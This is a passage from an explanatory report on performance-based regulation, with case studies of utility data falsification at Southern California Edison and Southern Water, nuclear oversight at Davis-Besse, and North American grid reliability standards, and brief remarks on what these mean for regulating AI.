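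In July 2026 the administration also proposed changing how the Department of Energy (DOE) writes future standards. In *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), the department said the change would permanently end mandates that raise costs and restrict choice. The National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* sets out the details. The DOE would have to follow fixed procedural steps when it tightened a standard, but would keep more freedom when it did not. A new standard would have to cut energy use by at least 10 percent, or save at least 2 quads, over 30 years. The department would also compare each efficiency level with the next less strict one to see whether the extra savings justified the extra cost.

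That comparison is a reasonable economic test, since the last few kilowatt-hours can be expensive to save. The threshold is more doubtful, because it could block small improvements even when they are cheap. Manufacturers were friendlier to this proposal than to the rescissions. Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reports that manufacturers expected a more predictable process but did not want the changes to apply retroactively to finished standards, while efficiency advocates warned of lost savings. Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill in August 2026 that would write similar changes into law and end the DOE's duty to review each standard every six years. The bill had no cosponsors by mid-September.

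Few of the proposed cuts have taken legal effect. The Western Journal reported in September that the DOE had not finalized any of the 17 rescissions or the July proposal. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described the department as considering the cuts. The 2014 refrigerator limits remain in force, and the stricter limits for 2029 and 2030 have not been repealed.

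## What happened when utilities were paid for measured performance?

Appliance and vehicle manufacturers face penalties for missing a limit, and their customers can also choose another brand. Because households cannot choose who owns the wires and pipes that serve their home, a public commission sets the prices an electricity or water network may charge. Since the 1980s, many commissions have made a company's income depend partly on its measured performance.

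### Prices based on cost

Under rate-of-return regulation, also called cost-of-service regulation, a commission estimates how much money the utility needs and sets prices to raise it. Leaving out taxes, the formula is

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

The rate base is the value of the utility's past investments, less the part that customers have already paid for. Depreciation is the part they pay for this year. Suppose a utility has operating costs of $300 million, depreciation of $40 million and a rate base of $1 billion, and the commission allows a return of 8 percent, or $80 million. The utility then needs $420 million in revenue. If it sells 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

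In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson predicted that a utility would invest too much if its allowed return on capital was higher than what it paid its investors, say 8 percent against 6. Suppose the utility can fix a weak part of its network either by hiring a maintenance crew for $9 million a year or by buying $100 million of equipment that lasts 25 years.

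The equipment costs $10 million in its first year, including $4 million in depreciation and $6 million for the capital. The crew costs less, but customers repay its wages at cost, so shareholders gain nothing from hiring it. For the equipment, customers pay the $4 million in depreciation plus an 8 percent return, for a total of $12 million, and shareholders keep the extra $2 million.

In the general version, a firm that minimizes its costs uses capital and labor until the ratio of their marginal products (the extra output from one more unit of each) equals r/w, where r is the cost of capital and w is the wage. Averch and Johnson showed that the regulated firm aims for a lower ratio:

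r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (s − r)/w

Here s is the allowed return, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit on returns constrains the firm. The firm acts as if capital were cheaper than it is. If s equals r, the second term is zero and the distortion disappears.

Economists who tested the prediction on American power companies in the 1970s got mixed results. Commissions can refuse to let a utility charge for wasteful investments, and they usually leave prices unchanged for several years between reviews. The utility keeps any money it saves during those years, so it has a reason to avoid waste that the simple model leaves out.

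### Price caps and what they leave out

A price cap is designed to strengthen that reason. The British economist Stephen Littlechild proposed one for British Telecom, which the government privatized in 1984. Each year the company could raise its average price by the rate of inflation minus X, a figure the regulator fixed in advance to reflect expected gains in efficiency. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2, the 10-cent price in the example could rise to 10.1 cents. If the utility cut its costs by $20 million more than expected, it would keep the savings until the regulator reset the price at the next review.

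A utility can also save money by letting its service get worse, and the basic formula does not penalize it for that. Electricity regulators track the average number of interruptions per customer each year and the average number of minutes each customer is without power. If a fault cuts off 100 of a utility's 1,000 customers for an hour, it adds 0.1 to the first average and 6 minutes to the second. If the utility has dismissed half its repair crews and the same fault takes 90 minutes to fix, it still adds 0.1 to the first average but adds 9 minutes to the second.

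In *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (2010), Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka compared 78 American utilities between 1993 and 1999, some of which had price caps or similar schemes. Utilities under these schemes had significantly longer outages, but not clearly more frequent ones. Outages were no longer than usual where the regulator had also set explicit standards for service quality. States did not assign the schemes at random, and utilities recorded outages in different ways, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the schemes from other differences. It is still some of the best evidence that a firm under pressure to cut costs will neglect what the regulator does not measure, and that measuring it can help.

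Performance-based ratemaking adds measures of performance, such as minutes of lost power, injuries or customer satisfaction, to the price formula. The commission sets a benchmark for each measure, and the company earns more for beating it and less for missing it.

Britain's current version for energy networks is called RIIO, for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". The energy regulator, Ofgem, introduced it in 2013. Each company submits a business plan, and Ofgem sets an allowance for its total spending. The company shares any saving or overspend with its customers, and it gains or loses money depending on its performance on outputs such as interruptions and customer satisfaction. Ofgem also deals with the bias that Averch and Johnson predicted. Broadly, it adds a fixed share of total spending to the company's asset value, whether the money went on equipment or wages, so the company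 can also earn a return on what it spends on repair crews.

The networks generally gave good service in the first round but earned more than Ofgem had intended. The charity Citizens Advice estimated in 2017 that customers would overpay by £7.5 billion over eight years, a figure the industry disputed. The National Audit Office concluded in *Electricity networks* (2020) that the companies had served customers well but at a higher cost than necessary, partly because Ofgem had set undemanding targets and generous budgets. Ofgem made the second round five years long instead of eight and cut the allowed returns. The third round began in April 2026 for transmission and gas networks, so it has not yet produced a full year of results.

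### Southern California Edison

Southern California Edison, which supplied electricity to about 13 million people, earned some of its rewards with false data, whereas the British companies earned their high returns within the rules. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated the company under performance-based ratemaking from 1997 to 2003. The CPUC considered cost-of-service regulation too complex to be effective and wanted to interfere less in managers' decisions, according to its *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008).

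One measure was customer satisfaction. The research company Maritz telephoned customers and asked them to rate Edison's service from 1 to 5, or "5+" if it had delighted them. The CPUC averaged the percentage of 5 and 5+ ratings across four parts of the business. The benchmark was 64 percent, and an average within 3 points of it had no effect. Each point beyond that was worth $2 million, up to $10 million a year, so an average of 70 percent earned Edison $6 million.

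Maritz was independent, but Edison supplied the list of customers to call. Employees who planned new electrical connections entered their own customers' telephone numbers, and they knew which entries Maritz's software would reject. When a customer seemed unhappy, some planners left the number blank or scrambled the digits, and others entered the number of a colleague or relative. Meter readers added a customer to the survey pool by pressing a button after a memorable conversation, so they could leave out one who had complained by not pressing it.

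Planners also lobbied customers, which the company called "selling the survey". They handed out pens and coffee cups with 5+ slogans, and some told customers that any score below 5 counted as a failure. One planner had to answer the phone with "Five-plus is a must".

In March 2003 an anonymous letter told a senior vice president that planners were supplying false numbers. Edison's internal auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter in November said that managers had encouraged the practice. Edison then hired outside lawyers, and in March 2004 it reported the matter to the CPUC. The company's report found deliberate misconduct by at least 36 people. The CPUC went further and found that falsification was pervasive among the planners, that some managers had encouraged it, and that others should have noticed it.

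The commission thought the scores themselves should have made managers suspicious. About half the planners had retired in 1996, and their inexperienced replacements faced a growing workload. Yet scores from 1997 to 2000 were 20 to 30 percent higher than before.

Edison's experts argued that the cheating had made no difference. Maritz completed surveys for only about 1.6 percent of the records it received, so by their calculation a planner would have to alter 62 records to affect one survey. This is a weak argument, because a random sample reproduces the bias of the list it comes from. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers would give a 5 or 5+, and planners remove 100 of the other 300. The expected score rises from 70 percent to 700 out of 900, or 78 percent, no matter how few people Maritz calls. The cheating would have had little effect only if planners had altered a small share of the records,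 and the commission did not believe they had altered so few.

Edison's better argument was that its scores for 2004 and 2005 did not fall appreciably after the cheating stopped. The commission attributed the level scores after 2001 partly to the planners' growing experience, which could also explain the later scores. It also conceded that nobody could reconstruct what had happened in those years. It cancelled all the satisfaction rewards, including those for parts of the business where it had not proved fraud.

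### Edison's missing injuries

The scheme also rewarded Edison for having few injuries. The CPUC added together minor cases that needed only first aid and more serious ones that the law required employers to record. Edison reported these totals:

| Year | First-aid cases | Legally recordable injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 |
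| 2001 | 96 | 413 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 |

A workplace should have many more cuts and bruises than serious injuries, so these figures were implausible. Edison later found 185 unreported first-aid cases from 2002 at one power station, more than twice the number it had reported for the whole company. An internal audit also found over 100 serious injuries missing from the 1998 records. With those included, serious injuries had risen by at least 4 percent that year instead of falling by 8 percent.

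Much of this came from poor records. Edison had no system for collecting all first-aid cases, and the manager who developed the scheme testified that he had not clearly understood what "first aid" meant. The older data behind the benchmark had the same gap. Employees also had reasons to hide injuries. Some teams lost a shared bonus if a member reported an injury, and some supervisors suggested that injured workers see their own doctor or record the lost time as vacation. Such a scheme can make a workplace more dangerous, because managers learn less about the minor accidents that may warn of a serious one.

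Edison had to refund $48 million in rewards and $32.7 million that customers had paid toward staff bonuses based on the same data. It also gave up $35 million in rewards it had claimed but not received, and paid a $30 million fine. The total was $146 million, according to the commission's press release (CPUC, 2008). Edison had proposed a fine of $2.5 million, and the maximum was $102 million. *Edison is hit hard for fraud on survey*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the judge who heard the case initially set the fine at $40 million because of the company's "excellent cooperation".

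The third measure, power cuts, got much less scrutiny. Another anonymous letter had alleged that employees manipulated those figures, but Edison maintained that they were reliable. CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009) ended that part of the case. Under the settlement, Edison kept $8 million in reliability rewards, gave up a claim to another $2 million and credited customers with $4 million. It also agreed not to propose new incentives for customer satisfaction or employee safety until after its 2015 rate cycle. Whoever wrote the letters received no compensation.

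### Southern Water

Southern Water, which treats sewage along part of England's south coast, falsified a physical measurement. The regulator Ofwat reviews the company's prices every five years, and the Environment Agency issues and enforces permits for its treatment works. In 2009 the agency handed responsibility for routine sampling of treated wastewater to the water companies. The results determined whether a company had complied with its permits, and Ofwat used them to set financial penalties.

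The sampling rules had a serious weakness, which Ofwat (2019) explained in its proposed penalty notice. Small treatment works sometimes release too little water to sample. Under the self-monitoring programme, a visit that found no flow counted as a pass, and the company did not have to come back. A separate sampling programme, under European law, required the company to reschedule the sample.

Southern Water's employees circulated lists of upcoming sampling dates, which operating staff should not have seen. When they expected a works to fail, they made sure there was no water to test by taking wastewater away in tankers or pumping it around inside the works until the sampler had left. The company later reviewed 584 "no flow" events from 2010 to 2017 and judged that 99 were very probably artificial and another 71 probably were.

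Ofwat's penalties gave Southern Water a strong motive to overstate its compliance. From 2015 one measure was the share of the region's population served by treatment works that met their permit conditions. The company paid nothing at 99.9 percent but £16.8 million a year at 99.8 percent or below, so a breach at a single large works could trigger the whole penalty. For 2015–16 Southern Water reported 100 percent and described its environmental compliance as the best in its history, but the corrected figure was 97.41 percent.

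The falsification came to light through employees' emails, although Ofwat had received Southern Water's figures for years. In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating the company's compliance data. Ofwat opened its own investigation and in June 2017 demanded board papers and other documents. While collecting them, Southern Water found emails about the sampling and hired lawyers, who searched about 3 million emails and attachments for phrases such as "no flow" and "next sample". The company told Ofwat about the falsification in March 2018.

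Ofwat calculated that the false data had saved Southern Water £75 million in penalties. In its final decision, Ofwat (2019) required the company to return £91.2 million to customers, which also reflected the delay. It also set a penalty of £37.7 million, the largest it had ever imposed relative to a company's size. It then reduced the payment to £3 million because Southern Water agreed to give customers a further £31.7 million in rebates and to repay the avoided penalties early, which Ofwat valued at £3 million. The company also promised not to pay staff bonuses for personal wastewater targets if it missed its own commitments.

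### The sewage that bypassed the sampling point

The company's £90 million criminal fine in July 2021 was for a different offense, releasing untreated sewage. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (2021), the company pleaded guilty to 51 counts covering 6,971 discharges from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. The discharges lasted 61,704 hours in total and released an estimated 16 to 21 billion litres.

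The judge described one works, Eastchurch, whose permit required it to treat up to 219 litres a second before diverting any sewage to storm tanks, which may overflow into the sea in exceptional conditions. The company had fixed a board across the inlet that cut the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second. The excess went into the tanks, which overflowed 257 times. The flow meter could not register more than 200 litres a second, and the company consistently told the Environment Agency in its reports that there had been no spills.

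A manager explained that "end of pipe compliance" had "always been king". The company concentrated on the quality of the treated water, which was sampled, and neglected the sewage that never reached the outlet pipe. The permit limited spills, and Ofwat's scheme penalised pollution incidents, but both relied on the company to report them. A regulator can therefore measure something and still fail to protect it, if that measure is much harder to check than another in the same rules.

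### Who chooses the sample

Maritz asked its survey questions properly, and a laboratory could test water accurately, but employees at both companies interfered earlier, by deciding which customers Maritz could call and whether there would be any water to test. Outside auditors who check only the survey or the laboratory would miss this. A regulator can prevent some of it by choosing the sample itself, keeping the dates secret and treating a missing result as a failure until the company proves otherwise.

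A regulator can also compare figures that should move together. Edison's ratio of minor to serious injuries was suspicious in every year the commission examined, and the rise in satisfaction after half the planners had left was suspicious too. Such comparisons require staff who know the industry well, and can only raise suspicion. In both cases the proof came from inside the company, after an anonymous letter or a demand for documents.

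False data can also distort later targets. In 2002 the CPUC raised Edison's satisfaction benchmark to 69 percent by averaging nine years of survey results, including some that employees had manipulated. It also based new injury benchmarks on recent data. A company that began reporting honestly would then be held to a target it had reached only by cheating.

The punishments were modest compared with the money at stake. A company that gains G by cheating, and must return G and pay a further penalty F if caught, comes out ahead on average if its chance of being caught is below G/(G + F). For Edison, which refunded $80.7 million and was fined $30 million, that threshold is 73 percent. For Southern Water, the corresponding amounts were £91.2 million and £37.7 million, which gives a threshold of 71 percent. The calculation ignores interest, legal costs and reputational damage, and it assumes that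 the whole refund was an improper gain. Even so, few managers who hide a failed sample would expect a 70 percent chance of being caught.

### The same company at every review

A utility commission cannot easily use its harshest sanction. Edison's customers needed electricity and Southern Water's needed working sewers, so each regulator had to keep dealing with the company it had punished. This long relationship also helped the regulators, because Ofwat could use later bills to recover the penalties Southern Water had avoided, and both companies had reason to cooperate with a body that would set their prices again. Both regulators reduced the penalty in return for cooperation or promises to reform.

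A long relationship can also make a regulator too trusting. When the CPUC reviewed the injury scheme halfway through, Edison proposed no changes and the CPUC agreed. The commission later wrote that incentive schemes "require a great deal of trust" in the utility's management. Southern Water's regulators had more warning. Utility Week's *Breakdown* records that Ofwat fined the company £20.3 million in 2008 for deliberately misreporting customer-service data, and IEMA's *Southern Water punished over 'shocking' wastewater spills* adds that the misconduct had let it raise prices by more than it should have. In 2009, the Environment Agency made Southern Water and the rest of the industry responsible for their own sampling.

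By 2021 Southern Water had 168 convictions and cautions. During the Environment Agency's investigation, employees had refused to hand over documents or answer questions, saying managers or the company's solicitor had told them to refuse. Johnson observed that fines of hundreds of thousands or a few million pounds had not changed the company's behavior. Sentencing principles allowed him to impose a much larger fine, up to a full year's pre-tax profit in the worst cases, because a fine had to affect shareholders as well as managers.

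In February 2026 Ofwat confirmed that the company had completed its commitments from 2019. Five months later the same judge sentenced it again, describing its criminal record as extensive in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Johnson* (Johnson, 2026). The new case covered five major pollution incidents between 2019 and 2021. According to the Environment Agency, the company had failed to maintain pumps and had reported pollution late. Because the incidents happened before or around the time of the £90 million fine, they cannot show whether a penalty of that size works better than the smaller ones did.

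## How do nuclear and grid regulators handle rare disasters?

Power cuts, workplace injuries and failed sewage samples happen often enough for a regulator to compare one year with the next. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for that comparison, and a country that goes twenty years without one may have very safe reactors or may have been lucky.

### What an accident-free record proves

A short calculation separates the two. Suppose that each year of running one reactor (a reactor-year) carries the same chance p of an accident, whatever happens at other reactors. The chance of n reactor-years without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still plausible after such a record, set that chance to 5 percent:

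(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can be 95 percent confident only that the death rate is below about 3 percent.

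The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects about 95 power reactors. Its usual benchmark for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down, is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor exactly met that figure, the country would have about one such accident a century. To confirm the figure from the accident record alone, the NRC would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take more than 300 years. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 39 percent chance of a decade without one.

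Worldwide experience helps only a little. Power companies have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with core damage at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima. That is about one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, but the reactors differed greatly in design. A single tsunami also caused three of the five cases, so they were not independent trials, as the formula assumes.

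### Goals, models and near misses

The NRC therefore regulates mostly by other means. In 1986 it adopted two numerical safety goals, expressed as shares of the risks people already face. According to an NRC policy paper, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying from cancer. Kadak (2008), an MIT lecture, converts these to annual risks of 1 in 2 million for early death within a mile of the site boundary and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer within ten miles.

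These goals are not a performance-based rule, because a company can exceed them without breaking the law. The commission calls them ["goals" and not limits]() and uses them mainly to decide whether a new requirement is worth its cost.

In 2000, the NRC's commissioners also declined to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right, although their advisory committee of outside experts had recommended it in 1998 (NRC, 2000). Proposals for numerical risk limits on AI raise the same choice between a goal and a limit.

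Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate whether a plant meets such goals. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. They then trace which pumps, valves and human actions would have to fail before the core was damaged, multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results. This lets them estimate the frequency of a very rare event from more common ones, such as pump failures, whose rates they can measure. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) applied the method to five American plants.

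The result depends on whether the analysts have thought of every path and whether failures they treat as separate share a cause. The NRC keeps its own simplified model of each plant, and Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reported that the NRC's results differed from the companies' by no more than 15 to 20 percent. Having a second model guards against a company that distorts its results, but two models built by the same method can omit the same accident.

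Reyes, then the NRC's senior staff official, was describing a programme for learning from near misses. Since 1979 NRC analysts have reviewed equipment failures and other incidents at every plant and calculated the probability that each incident would lead to core damage. They call an incident a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. The agency can count precursors every year, which it cannot usefully do with meltdowns.

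The Maintenance Rule, in force since 1996, is closer to an ordinary performance-based rule. A company sets reliability goals for equipment that matters to safety, tracks whether the equipment meets them, and must act when it doesn't. Since 2000 the NRC has also collected performance indicators from each plant, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns and the amount of cooling water that leaks. It combines these with inspection findings and gives each indicator and finding a color, from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. Resident inspectors work full-time at every plant.

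### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

All of these methods were in use while acid corroded the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a FirstEnergy plant in Ohio. The plant cools its reactor core with pressurized water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel is six inches of carbon steel over a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. In March 2002, workers found that cracked nozzles had leaked and that the acid had dissolved a pineapple-sized hole through the carbon steel. Only the lining still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

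The hole had been growing for at least four years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout that time, and had given it only green ratings after introducing color-coded ratings. One reason was that Davis-Besse's leakage stayed under the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources, which the agency had set in 1973 based on what instruments could then detect. Leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve, leakage settled between 0.15 and 0.25, still at least double the old level.

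FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The daily estimates of total leakage varied by more than that, and some were negative. Any leak through the vessel was illegal, but the estimates didn't show where the water was coming from.

Other evidence was easier to see. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the vessel lid. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them important and would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting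 the reactor.

The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, but that knowledge did not reach the people at Davis-Besse. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refueling had not heard of the agency's own bulletins on the subject, and in 1999 the NRC had closed the office that analysed operating experience. The plant also received fewer inspection hours because it had a good reputation and regional staff were dealing with plants that seemed worse.

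### Seven more weeks

The NRC could have shut down the reactor before anyone found the hole. After inspectors discovered dangerous cracks at a South Carolina plant in 2001, the agency asked the owners of similar reactors to examine their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of February 16.

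Risk assessment played a part in that decision. The staff put the chance that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that core damage would follow at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. The NRC calculated the added risk for the seven weeks as about 1 in 200,000, although scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000.

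Even these estimates exceeded the NRC's own guidelines. It generally refused permanent license changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and for temporary changes it suggested a ceiling of 1 in 2 million. Officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. Three professors of nuclear engineering who advised GAO found a more serious fault in the calculation, because it left out corrosion. They also thought that the uncertainty, properly estimated, would have been too wide for the result to be of much use.

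NRC analysts recalculated the risk once they knew about the hole. Reyes reported an added core-damage probability of 6 in 1,000, which made Davis-Besse a significant precursor.

The new figure is more than a thousand times the earlier one. The two are not strictly comparable, because the later analysis also covered faulty pumps and debris that could have blocked the emergency cooling system, and it was not limited to the seven weeks. But most of the difference arises because the first calculation was made without knowing the plant's true condition.

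NRC staff felt unable to order a shutdown without proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of a shutdown had largely driven the decision. The NRC denied this, and GAO could not settle the matter from the agency's records because officials had not documented the key meetings.

FirstEnergy had also misled its regulator. The NRC found in its enforcement notice, *EA-05-071*, that the company had willfully given incomplete and inaccurate answers about its nozzles, and proposed a $5.45 million penalty. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, this was the largest fine in the agency's history, and FirstEnergy paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice. The two-year shutdown cost it far more, about $640 million.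 For over a decade, mainly to save money, the company had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect.

### What the NRC changed

An NRC task force made 51 recommendations. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor lids, trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and rebuilt its system for sharing operating experience. Many companies replaced their lids with ones made from more crack-resistant alloys. GAO thought another such hole had become unlikely, but that the NRC could still miss a different problem.

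GAO's main worry was safety culture, the priority that managers and workers give to safety. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners had decided to judge a company's management only by its plant's results, as a performance-based rule would. GAO objected that results reveal bad management late, sometimes after the plant has become dangerous. Finland, Sweden, Canada and Britain were already assessing safety culture directly. The NRC answered that doing so would draw it into running the plants. In its formal reply (NRC, 2004), it also complained that GAO's account lacked balance.

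The agency later moved some way towards GAO's position. It added safety culture to its reviews. It also revised its guidance on problems that affect a whole plant, such as human error and slow repairs, as it explained in *Improvements to the Reactor Oversight Process*. In 2006 GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* found that oversight had improved but was still slow to catch early signs of decline.

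### Plants that inspect one another

American nuclear companies also have a private body that examines management directly. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they believed another meltdown at any plant would threaten every reactor in the country. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and gives it a rating. INPO shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

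INPO keeps its reports from the public because it believes workers will speak more openly to colleagues than to a regulator. It can also pressure executives in ways that the NRC avoids. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding control-room staff asleep. INPO then told the owner's board that corporate management was at fault, and the company's two top executives soon left. The NRC's order mattered too, since INPO cannot close a plant and its members have little reason to obey it without a regulator to back it.

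The average American reactor produced less than 60 percent of its potential output around 1980 and has produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns have become far less common. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but companies also had strong financial reasons to run their plants better. INPO's teams, like the NRC's inspectors, failed to find the hole at Davis-Besse.

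### Has nuclear safety cost too much?

Other critics think the NRC is too cautious. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025) accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks without considering the harm its caution does. Between 1954 and 1978, according to the order, the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more fees.

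Trump gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on license extensions for old ones within a year, and it must cap its fees. It must also reorganize and cut staff, though not necessarily in licensing. Finally, it must reduce the "unnecessary burdens" of the oversight process that had rated Davis-Besse green.

The argument that nuclear regulators neglect the downsides of strict rules is persuasive. People blame a regulator for a nuclear accident, but not for the deaths from air pollution when a company builds a coal plant instead, so the regulator will tend to ask for more safeguards. In 2024 Congress told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily, and the agency can use its safety goals to decide when a plant is already safe enough.

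The licensing record gives the critics less support. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They abandoned two others half-built in South Carolina and never started the rest, mostly because natural gas had become cheap and construction costs had soared. Vogtle's new reactors cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened seven years late. Its builders had started work before the design was complete, and the reactor's designer went bankrupt. NRC approvals for design changes caused some of the delay, but not most of it.

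In the order, Trump also called the NRC's model of radiation harm scientifically unsound. The model assumes that harm is proportional to the dose, however small. The US National Academies' 2006 review of low-dose radiation found the model consistent with the evidence. Very small doses cause so few extra cancers, if any, that researchers would need enormous studies to detect them, so data is lacking here, as it is for the accident rate.

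### Part 53

In 2019, Congress asked for a more flexible licensing system. The NRC's existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for those designs. The commissioners approved an alternative, Part 53, on March 26, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. The rule took nearly six years to write, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

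Part 53 is an optional alternative to the NRC's older licensing rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive. Applicants can use risk assessment to determine which safety requirements their design needs, and Beveridge & Diamond advise them to start that analysis early. A companion NRC proposal would let applicants rely on design approvals already granted by the energy and defense departments (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*).

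NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and perhaps cost applicants half as much, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency estimates net savings of $152 million or $203 million, depending on the discount rate, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*. Either amount is less than 1 percent of Vogtle's cost. Simpler designs could save much more than simpler licensing, if the new rule encourages companies to build them.

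Risk assessment is also weakest for new designs, because they have no operating record from which to estimate failure rates. By the rule of three, a new valve that has worked 300 times in a row could still fail as often as once in 100 uses. The NRC can make up for this with wide safety margins and extra testing, as it traditionally has, but Part 53's supporters hope to reduce those costs.

### From voluntary to mandatory grid standards

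In August 2003, while FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant was still closed, several of the company's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that it had not cut back far enough. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realize what was happening. Other lines overloaded and shut down, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Reyes's staff counted three nuclear precursors from the blackout, because reactors need outside electricity to run their normal cooling systems.

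The industry had rules against much of this. Utilities had set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and it wrote voluntary standards for running the grid. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy and others had violated several of the standards, but NERC had no power to fine anyone.

Congress voted in 2005 to make the standards mandatory, and the first mandatory ones took effect in 2007. Congress divided the work between two bodies. NERC, a private nonprofit corporation, drafts the standards with industry engineers, who also vote on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the text itself. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties.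 FERC reviews the penalties and can also investigate on its own. Some proposals for regulating AI copy this arrangement.

### Keeping the grid at 60 hertz

One of the standards is almost purely performance-based. Alternating current in North America should reverse direction and back 60 times a second, or 60 hertz. The frequency falls across the whole connected grid when power stations produce less than customers use, and rises when they produce more. If it moves too far from 60 hertz, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can make a shortage worse.

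Dozens of operators each balance supply and demand in their own area. NERC scores them every minute:

score = 100 × [2 − (E ÷ K) × ΔF ÷ ε²]

E is the area's imbalance in megawatts, which is negative when the area is short of power. K, in megawatts per hertz, reflects the size of the area. ΔF is the difference between the actual and the scheduled frequency, and ε is a target for the whole grid, which is 0.018 hertz in the east. An operator's average score over any 12 months must be at least 100.

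When the frequency is 0.01 hertz too low, an area with a K of 1,000 scores 138 if it is 20 megawatts short and 77 if it is 40 megawatts short. A score of 77 would be a failure if it continued all year. If the area has 20 megawatts too much, it scores 262, because its error helps correct everyone else's. A separate limit bars an operator from staying too far out of balance for more than 30 minutes in a row.

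An operator may balance its area with gas turbines, dams, batteries or power bought from a neighbor. Regulators can measure few hazards as well as they can measure this balance, and the measurements would be difficult to game because instruments take them continuously, neighbors meter the same connecting lines and everyone on the grid shares one frequency.

### Fourteen years to a cold-weather standard

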